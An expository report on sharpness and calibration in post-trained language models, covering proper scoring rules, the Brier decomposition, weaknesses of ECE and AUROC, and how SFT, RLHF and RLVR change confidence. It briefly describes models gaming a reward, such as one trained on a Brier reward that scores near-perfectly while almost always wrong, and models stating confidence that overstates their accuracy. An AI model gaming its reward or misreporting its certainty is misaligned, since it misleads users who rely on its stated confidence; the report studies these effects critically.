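# Sharpness and calibration in post-trained language models

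## Calibration, sharpness and post-training

Calibration and sharpness are properties of probabilistic forecasts. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A forecast is sharp if it concentrates its probability on few outcomes, so "95% chance of rain" is sharper than "60% chance of rain", whether or not it rains. Both terms come from statistics and meteorology, and researchers now apply them to large language models.

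A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and picking one. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text solely to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions, please the people who rate its answers, or solve problems whose solutions a program can check.

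After post-training, a model often puts more of its probability on a single answer than it did before. This may be because the model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, in which case it should be more certain. But training can also raise the probability of whatever answer the model already favoured, right or wrong, which makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. The probabilities alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart. There is some reason to worry about the second, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that post-training damages calibration.

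### Sharpness subject to calibration

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that a good forecaster maximizes sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that the best forecaster is the sharpest of those who are calibrated. They had in mind forecasts of quantities such as wind speed at a wind farm, but the standard also fits post-trained language models well.

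Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so measuring it requires a record of what happened. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can compute it before the outcomes are known. This makes sharpness easy to measure but nearly worthless on its own. Pohle (2020) points out in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that a forecaster who puts all the probability on one value is perfectly sharp but may be very wrong.

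Gneiting and his co-authors showed why calibration alone is not enough, using a simplified simulation of weather forecasting. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ,1). Here μ represents the current state of the atmosphere, which is everything a forecaster could know, and the remaining variance of 1 is unpredictable. The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports N(μ,1). The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports N(0,2), the long-run distribution of the outcomes (a variance of 1 from μ, plus 1 from the noise).

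Statisticians usually check calibration by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly, with a tenth of the outcomes below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th. Both forecasters pass this check. The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges held 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's held 90.7%. For the 50% ranges, the figures were 51.2% and 51.3%. Calibration alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster, but its ranges were narrower. Its 90% range was 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

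The simulation also shows that a pooled check can miss errors that offset each other. An "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but mixes into each forecast a second bell curve, shifted one unit up or down at random. Every forecast is distorted, but the distortions cancel over many rounds, so the percentiles are spread evenly (90.1% of outcomes fall in the 90% range). The most popular calibration measure for language models, discussed below, has the same weakness.

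Pohle reworked the example with some less competent forecasters. One knows μ but gets its sign wrong, reporting N(−μ,1). This forecaster is exactly as sharp as the ideal one, but the mean squared error of the central forecast is 5, against 1 for the ideal forecaster and 2 for the climatological one. A more realistic forecaster sees μ only through noise of variance σ² but still reports a variance of 1. This forecaster is overconfident, because it states real information with more certainty than the information supports. Its mean squared error is 1 + σ², so when the noise variance exceeds 1, it does worse than the climatological forecaster, who knows nothing about the day. If the forecaster allows for the noise by pulling the central forecast towards zero and widening the range, the error drops to 1 + σ²/(1 + σ²), which is always below the climatological forecaster's 2.

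In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the same as the ideal forecaster. They wrote that they stated this "deliberately" loosely, because they did not know which notion of calibration would make it true. They did know that several weak notions would not, since they could construct forecasters that met a weak condition and were sharper than the ideal. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) offered a proof of a limited version, but according to Pohle the proof was wrong. A correct proof came in 2011. It relies on scoring rules, which are also used to apply the idea to question answering.

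### Scoring right and wrong answers

When a language model answers a question, the outcome to forecast is usually whether the answer is right. The outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's confidence x is a number between 0 and 1. The capital of France is not random, so a model with complete information could report 100% confidence every time and still be calibrated. The information available to the model limits how sharp its forecasts can be while remaining calibrated. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) includes this limit when it restates the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, adding "on the basis of the available information set".

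A scoring rule turns each pair of x and y into a number. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is the squared error (x − y)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. It is easy to verify that it is proper. If the true chance of a right answer is p, the expected score is

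$$p(1-p) + (x-p)^2,$$

and the only part that the forecaster controls vanishes at x = p. (Some authors flip the sign. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, subtracts the squared error from 1, so that higher is better.)

The logarithmic score is −ln x for a right answer and −ln(1 − x) for a wrong one. Lower is again better, and the score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme claims far more harshly when they are wrong. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. This can change a ranking. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin (0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite. Statisticians disagree about whether one such error should outweigh the rest of a forecaster's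 record, which is a value judgment.

Accuracy, the measure on most leaderboards, corresponds to a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The score depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

The measure that language-model researchers report most often is not a scoring rule at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

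$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower is better. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A higher AUROC is better, and 1 is perfect while 0.5 is no better than chance.

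An invented example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose a model answers a set of questions, half of them easy and half hard. It gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Three versions of the model give the same answers and differ only in how confident they are in them.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score if the confidence were accurate |
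|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 99% / 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The version that always states 60% is the climatological forecaster again. Its ECE is zero because all its answers fall in one bin, where its underconfidence on easy questions cancels its overconfidence on hard ones, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that a model can push ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. More generally, Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make a calibration score as small as desired, so anyone looking for expertise should instead use the Brier score, which also reflects how well the forecaster sorts the cases.

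Another defect of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review according to which this choice is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not. If two papers report ECEs of 0.08 and 0.11 with different bins, we can conclude little about which model is better calibrated.

AUROC has the opposite flaw. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is 0.81 for both the 90/30 and the 99/80 version. A model could assign at least 99% confidence to every answer, with differences only in the decimals, and still have a good AUROC.

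The Brier score ranks the three versions sensibly. It puts the 99/80 version last, behind the one that cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones, so overconfidence can worsen the score more than the underlying knowledge improves it. The score alone does not show whether a bad result comes from ignorance or overconfidence, but splitting it into components can.

The last column of the table illustrates the proof of the 2007 conjecture. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) defined the required notion of calibration as auto-calibration, which means that whenever the forecaster issues a given forecast, the outcomes in those cases follow exactly that forecast. For such a forecaster, the score implied by the stated probabilities equals the actual score on average. The implied score depends only on the forecasts, so it measures sharpness. Ranking auto-calibrated forecasters by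 sharpness is therefore the same as ranking them by expected score. The ideal forecaster has the best expected score under any proper rule, so it must also be the sharpest of them. The implied and actual scores are equal in the first two rows. The third row has an implied score of 0.08 and an actual score of 0.28, so its sharpness is not evidence of good forecasts.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Dimitriadis and colleagues proved a strong form of this principle. If two forecasts are calibrated, the sharper one scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. But perfect auto-calibration is hard and perhaps impossible to reach in practice, as Tsyplakov himself pointed out. Real language models are all miscalibrated to some degree, so for them the principle describes the goal, and two actual models have to be compared by their scores.

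Developers rarely publish these measures, even though calculating them requires only a confidence and a label of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability benchmarks but no calibration results. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, but later releases did not continue the practice.

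### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the ones before:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, but that doesn't necessarily give it a usable probability for an *answer*. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the capital of France. A model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each string has its own probability, though all three mean the same thing. The paper therefore adds up the probabilities of all strings that give the same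 answer. The result is the answer distribution, which has one probability for Paris, another for Rome and another for Berlin. This is a probabilistic forecast in the 2007 sense, with the correct answer as the outcome, and most of the dispute about post-training concerns how it changes this distribution.

Researchers can't add up the probabilities of every possible string, so they estimate the answer distribution by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times, sampling tokens according to its probabilities, and use a program or another model to extract the answer from each reply.

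A setting called temperature controls how randomly tokens are picked. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5, if there are only two possible tokens, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

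Temperature therefore changes a model's sharpness without any learning, and lowering it can make the model look considerably better. Fan tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 mathematics problems, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the accuracy of a single sample from 38.8% to 51.5%. The model had learned nothing new and only sampled its more probable tokens more often. Any study that credits training with a gain in accuracy has to rule out that the training only sharpened the model's output distribution, as lowering the temperature does.

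Temperature acts on tokens, so changing it can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, always in the same wording, and answer B 60% of the time, in three wordings at 20% each, and the first token determines the wording. At T = 1, B is more likely. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared and then normalised. The squares are 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A is now more likely, at 57%. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration at temperature 1, where samples reflect the distribution the model learned.

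### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its logarithmic score on each next token of real text. The resulting base model continues text rather than conversing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009.

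Lambert divides post-training into three methods. One of them, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. It uses the same formula as pretraining, the logarithmic score on each token, but on different text. The model learns to predict how the writers of the examples would reply. If the examples, which are now often written by other AI models, contain no hedges, the model learns to answer without hedging, whether or not it has learned the facts behind the examples.

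Preference training replaces imitation with comparison. People, or models standing in for them, look at two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that predicts these choices by giving each answer a grade, and then train the language model to produce answers with high grades. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started:

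$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the grade, π the model in training, π_ref the model before this stage, KL a measure of the distance between their distributions, and β the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but uses no separate reward model. It directly adjusts the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods train the model to give answers that a judge likes. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

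In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the most recent of the three, an automatic check replaces the judge. The model receives a reward of 1 if the check finds its mathematics answer or code correct, and 0 otherwise. The common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each with the group's average reward, and makes the better ones more probable. According to Fan, this maximizes the chance that a single sample is correct. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, regardless of any confidence the model expresses. Of all these objectives, only the logarithmic score used in pretraining and SFT is a proper scoring rule, and in SFT it scores predictions of the teacher's text.

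Most companies publish little about how they combine these stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, so researchers on this topic rely on it heavily. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the intermediate models along with the data and code for every stage. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the larger of its two sizes, base training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 days.

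The data shrink even more steeply than the time. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 2.3 million worked examples for SFT, written by two other reasoning models, and then about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO. A parallel line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which lets researchers study the effect of reward separately from that of imitation.

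Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last phases of base training to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. This makes the line between base and post-trained models less clear and complicates every comparison of the two.

### Token, sampled and stated confidence

There are at least three ways to get a confidence out of a language model, and results for one need not hold for another.

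Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It is available for every answer without extra work, but the product of these probabilities becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often take a per-token average (the geometric mean) to compare answers of different lengths. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer, an estimate of that answer's weight in the answer distribution. Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is whatever the model expresses in words or numbers, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer, which is harder to turn into a number.

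Suppose a model names the Drava in 62 of 100 replies to a question about a river. Its sampled confidence is 62%. The exact sentence in its first reply may have had a probability of 3%, since dozens of other sentences would have given the same answer. If a user asks how sure it is, the model may write "95%". These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A reader might act on either 62% or 95%, but at most one of them can match how often such answers are right.

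When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, token probability and repeated sampling measure the same thing. The letter's probability is the answer's probability, and sampling at temperature 1 estimates it. This is one reason why so many calibration studies use multiple-choice tests. The two measures diverge when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning almost entirely determines the final letter. That letter may have a probability of 99% in every run, even if four runs in ten end on a different letter from the other six. Token confidence then measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning before it, and is a poor guide to whether another attempt would reach the same answer.

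A model generates its stated confidence as text, which has a probability of its own, so the same model can write "80%" in one run and "95%" in the next. The calculation does not inherently link this number to the model's probability distribution over answers, so any relationship between them has to come from training.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found over- and underconfidence in all three. The three can differ in calibration, so a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Developers and researchers with access to a model's internals can use its token probabilities, but chatbot users and the software agents that act on a chatbot's output mostly see only the text. Evidence that a stage of training worsened the calibration of token probabilities therefore does not by itself show that users get worse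 advice about what to believe.

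## How to tell earned sharpness from overconfidence

Researchers can test a stage of post-training in the same way whichever kind of confidence they extract. They ask the model the same questions before and after the stage, and record each answer, the model's confidence in it and whether it was right. They then compare the two versions' Brier scores to see which forecast better, and split the scores into components to see why.

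### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard method in 1973, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits him with the first decomposition of this type. Group the answers by confidence, so that group i holds a share w_i of the answers, all with confidence x_i, and a fraction a_i of them are right. Write ā for the overall accuracy. Then

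$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (x_i - a_i)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a (1 - \bar a)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster wants little miscalibration and a lot of resolution.

The proof takes two steps, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out. Within a group the confidence is fixed, so the average squared error is (x_i − a_i)² plus the variance of the outcomes in that group. Averaged over groups, this is miscalibration plus the within-group variance. The total variance of the outcomes is the within-group variance plus the variance between the groups' accuracies, which is the resolution. So the within-group variance equals outcome variance minus resolution, and substituting that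 gives the formula. (Some older work calls the within-group variance "sharpness". It depends on the outcomes, so it is not sharpness in the sense of Gneiting and colleagues.)

Miscalibration and resolution can both be understood by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score, and resolution is how much better the resulting forecasts score than a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy.

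In a hypothetical example, versions A, B and C of a model all answer half of their questions with 90% accuracy and the other half with 50% accuracy. They differ only in their confidence. Version D has learned more, and its accuracy is 95% on the first half and 65% on the second.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, easy / hard | 70% / 70% | 90% / 50% | 99% / 80% | 95% / 65% |
| Success rate, easy / hard | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 95% / 65% |
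| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 70% | 89.5% | 80% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Outcome variance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.219 | 0.1375 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.195 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

C is the sharpest of the four and ranks its answers exactly as well as B, yet it scores worse than A. But C has lost no information, because anyone who knows its track record can read its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 50%, which turns C into B and recovers the whole 0.049. D is also sharper than B, but its answers are better by enough to justify the extra confidence.

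A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has the better Brier score. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't prove better calibration, as *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) warns. It may come from higher resolution or, as with D, higher accuracy.

D is a better forecaster than B, but it has less resolution and a slightly lower AUROC. Training helped most on the hard questions, so the two groups are now 30 points apart instead of 40, which leaves less difference to detect. Someone who compared only AUROC before and after training would conclude that training had slightly damaged the model's ability to sort its answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that the outcome variance depends on accuracy, so it is comparable only within one model and dataset. Post-training usually changes accuracy, so researchers can't interpret each of the three terms as if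 the other two had stayed the same.

The split also has a practical flaw. Real confidences rarely take only a few values, so researchers have to bin them, and then the three terms no longer add up exactly. With ten bins, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. C is only 0.009 worse than A, so the discrepancy is a third to two-thirds as large as the difference between them.

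### Why single measures mislead

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Many studies report that it falls with post-training. In the example, the average entropy of the forecast that an answer is right or wrong falls from 0.73 bits for B to 0.61 for D and 0.40 for C, so the fall is larger for C, the version that learned nothing. Like any measure of sharpness, entropy doesn't take outcomes into account.

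A fall in ECE is harder to dismiss, since ECE uses the outcomes. But suppose C's accuracy rises as D's did, to 95% and 65%, while its confidence stays at 99% and 80%. Its ECE drops from 0.195 to 0.095. It is better calibrated because its accuracy has moved closer to its confidence, but it is no more cautious. The average confidence of its wrong answers has hardly changed (82%, down from 83%), so someone who relies on low confidence as a warning is little better off. To catch this, a study has to report accuracy and mean confidence alongside ECE. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence also shows whether the model is over- or underconfident overall, which ECE does not.

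ECE can also fall while the ranking of answers gets worse. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with a variant that had gone through RLHF, measuring sampled confidence from 16 answers to each question. Their calibration error, a root-mean-square relative of ECE, fell from 0.365 to 0.325, which on its own would suggest a modest improvement. But AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so the confidence no longer carried any information about which answers were right. Matta and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes output more confident but uncertainty less accurate. One pair of models and 200 questions per task are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, particularly as the ranking was poor to begin with.

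Even a proper score can mislead on its own when the model chooses the answers it is scored on, because it rewards honest confidence in those answers whether or not they are correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small Qwen 3 model on mathematics problems with the Brier score as the only reward. On the test problems, the model reached a Brier score of 0.0009, an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.98, all close to perfect, but its accuracy was 0.13%. Outcome variance, ā(1 − ā), vanishes at 0% accuracy just as it does at 100%, so a model that is always wrong gets an excellent Brier score if it always reports near-zero confidence.

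Resolution doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls as confidence increases. If B swapped its confidence levels, giving 50% to the easy questions and 90% to the hard ones, its resolution would still be 0.04, but its AUROC would fall to 0.26. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth yet has the highest possible resolution.

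A before-and-after comparison needs at least accuracy, mean confidence, a proper score, a calibration error and a measure of ranking. The choice of proper score can matter. On the logarithmic score, C does about as badly as a forecaster who answers 50% every time (0.693 for both). If C lowered its confidence on hard questions from 80% to 75%, it would beat A on the Brier score (0.205 against 0.210) but still trail it on the logarithmic score (0.653 against 0.611). A researcher who chooses the score after seeing the results can therefore choose which model comes out ahead. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the score reordered competing models, and advises matching the score to the decision at stake.

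Differences in question difficulty add noise that can hide a difference like the one between A and C. Subtracting the two versions' squared errors on each question and then averaging the differences reduces this noise. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for models that forecast events on prediction markets. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the questions 10,000 times, and uses only questions that both models answered in readable form, because unreadable answers are not spread randomly across models. The same precaution matters for base models, which often fail to answer in the requested format.

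### Concentration and the probability of the right option

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can see the probability of every option. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used this test in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, which mainly studies whether training on Arabic helps a model with related languages such as Hebrew. They fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, with a single digit as the target answer. Then they tested the models on 100 questions in each of six other languages and measured the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4.

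They computed three measures from these probabilities. The first is entropy, which ranges from 0 to 2 bits for four options. The second is the top-two margin, which is the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. The third is the average probability of the correct option. The first two show whether the distribution has become more concentrated, and the third shows whether the correct option has become more likely. They also tested five of the models without fine-tuning, letting each write out its reasoning before it gave the digit.

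| Model and change | Entropy (bits) | Top-two margin | Probability of correct option | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuning | −0.34 | +0.28 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning | −0.63 | +0.24 | +0.23 | +22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuning | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuning | +0.13 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuning | +0.42 | −0.17 | −0.01 | +1.3 |
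| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | −1.15 | +0.61 | +0.45 | +41.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | −0.33 | +0.13 | +0.02 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | −0.30 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.7 |

OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models earned their sharpness. Their probabilities became more concentrated, and much of the shifted probability went to the right option. Lowering the temperature could not have done this, because it doesn't change which of four single digits is most probable and so can't change accuracy. Haj Ahmed and colleagues doubt that the models learned anything about languages, because the gains were large in French and Korean as well as Hebrew, and reasoning produced similar gains without training. They think fine-tuning taught the models to express existing knowledge in this format. Whether they are right doesn't affect how to judge the probabilities as forecasts, since the forecasts improved either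 way.

In Amharic, GPT-OSS-120B became less concentrated as it improved. Its entropy rose by 0.18 bits, while the probability of the correct option rose by 0.12 and accuracy rose from 30% to 52%. Haj Ahmed and colleagues write that entropy fell in every language, but their own figures contradict this. A model that starts out confidently wrong may have to become less sharp to improve.

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning is the opposite case. Its entropy fell almost to zero (0.001 bits), so it put nearly all the probability on one digit for every question, but its accuracy stayed at about 88%. Treating that digit's probability as 100% confidence gives a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who said 87.5% every time would have scored better, at 0.109. Part of this is an artefact, because the written reasoning often already names the answer ("the correct answer is 3"). This affects the probability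 of the correct option less, since repeating a conclusion raises that probability only when the conclusion is right.

A rise in the probability of the correct option is not always evidence of learning. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base put 5 points more on the correct option, with hardly any gain in accuracy. It had already favoured the correct option on 76% of the questions. General sharpening raises the correct option's probability on those questions and lowers it on the rest, so the average can rise even if the model favours the same options as before. To separate learning from sharpening, one could lower the original model's temperature until its entropy matches that of the fine-tuned model, then compare the probabilities they give the correct option. Sharpening doesn't explain any extra probability from the fine-tuned model.

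This measure is also flawed because it is not a proper score. Suppose a model's evidence supports one option at 60% and another at 40%. If the model reports these numbers, the expected probability it assigns to the correct option is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it assigns 100% to the first option, that expected probability rises to 0.60. The measure therefore rewards exaggeration and can't replace the Brier score.

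Although Haj Ahmed and colleagues call this part of their work a calibration analysis, the three measures together don't show calibration either, because none of them compares confidence with accuracy. They interpret the rise in entropy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct as interference with a model that was already well calibrated. But its accuracy did not fall, and if the model was overconfident at the start, spreading out its probabilities may have made it more trustworthy. An ECE or Brier score on the same answers would show which interpretation is right.

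### Are a policy's probabilities forecasts?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a policy's probabilities are the rates at which it chooses them. This is a serious objection to treating the probability of an answer as an estimate of how likely it is to be right, as this report has done so far. Suppose a student is 60% sure of option B in a multiple-choice exam that gives a point for a right answer and deducts nothing for a wrong one. She should write B every time, even if she sits the exam a hundred times. She makes no mistake in doing so, but by the standard of sampled confidence she is 100% sure and badly overconfident.

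*SanSi* (2026) notes that when a language model is rewarded for right answers, its expected reward is the probability it gives the correct option. This is greatest when all the probability is on one option, so the reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will lead to overconfidence for the same reason.

Matta and colleagues call the disputed premise "sampling faithfulness." It is the assumption that a model's credence in an answer, meaning its degree of belief that the answer is right, equals the rate at which it produces that answer. They observe that work on sampled confidence usually relies on this assumption without mentioning it. They also point out that a rational agent who gains only from right answers always gives the one it thinks most likely, so it violates the assumption whenever it is unsure.

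The philosophers Keeling and Street (2024) had raised similar doubts in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that we can't straightforwardly infer a model's credence in an answer from the share of samples that give it, because that share depends on the temperature, which the user sets. They consider the temperature used in training, typically 1, the best candidate for a neutral setting, but even then they find no account of why credences should show up in the distribution of answers. Their defence of temperature 1 also seems weaker after reinforcement learning, when the probabilities no longer reflect only what the model learned about the next token.

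The objection also applies to base models. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that neither next-token training nor preference training requires an answer's probability to match how often it is right. A base model predicts text, so if most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the model should give that mistake a high probability. We therefore need an explanation for why a base model's answer probabilities are calibrated at all.

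One reply is that people use token probabilities as confidence whatever they represent. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) describes the token distribution as the model's "belief" and uses it to choose the best of several answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats token probabilities as a direct measure of the model's certainty. A program that uses these probabilities to flag doubtful answers for human review will flag nothing if every answer comes with 99%. Keeling and Street describe the engineering view behind such uses, that a calibrated signal is useful whether or not it reflects a credence. They think researchers want more than calibration, since many say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person instead.

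Training by reward can also produce probabilities that work as forecasts, depending on what is rewarded. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to output a probability for uncertain events such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, but two other reinforcement learning algorithms left them well calibrated, as did GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *SanSi* describes a reward that subtracts the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On average, training on this reward follows the Brier score. In each of three training runs, the resulting decision model had a lower ECE than the same model trained by supervised learning (0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079).

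The objection does not apply to stated confidence. Always writing B doesn't show that the student is overconfident, but if she says she is 100% sure, her statement is false. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) defines the requirement in these terms, as a match between the confidence a model reports with its answers and how often those answers are right. Training also shapes the reported number, perhaps because raters like a confident tone, but this would only explain why a report is false, not make it accurate.

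Some evidence suggests that capable models resemble the student. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, which were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about what to do, and checked whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict all the responses. It predicted the strongest models' responses well. When making decisions, these models came close to following a threshold rule, acting whenever the hidden number exceeded a certain value. A model like this makes the same choice nearly every time even when its belief is only moderately above the threshold, so how often it makes that choice exaggerates its belief.

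A single request for a probability did much better, capturing over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power in the best models, though considerably less in weak ones. Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the hidden number's scale, so their result supports using stated confidence to rank cases by belief more than it supports the exact figures. It also doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, since a model can be both consistent and overconfident. The belief itself also varies from run to run. In the two models they tested for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

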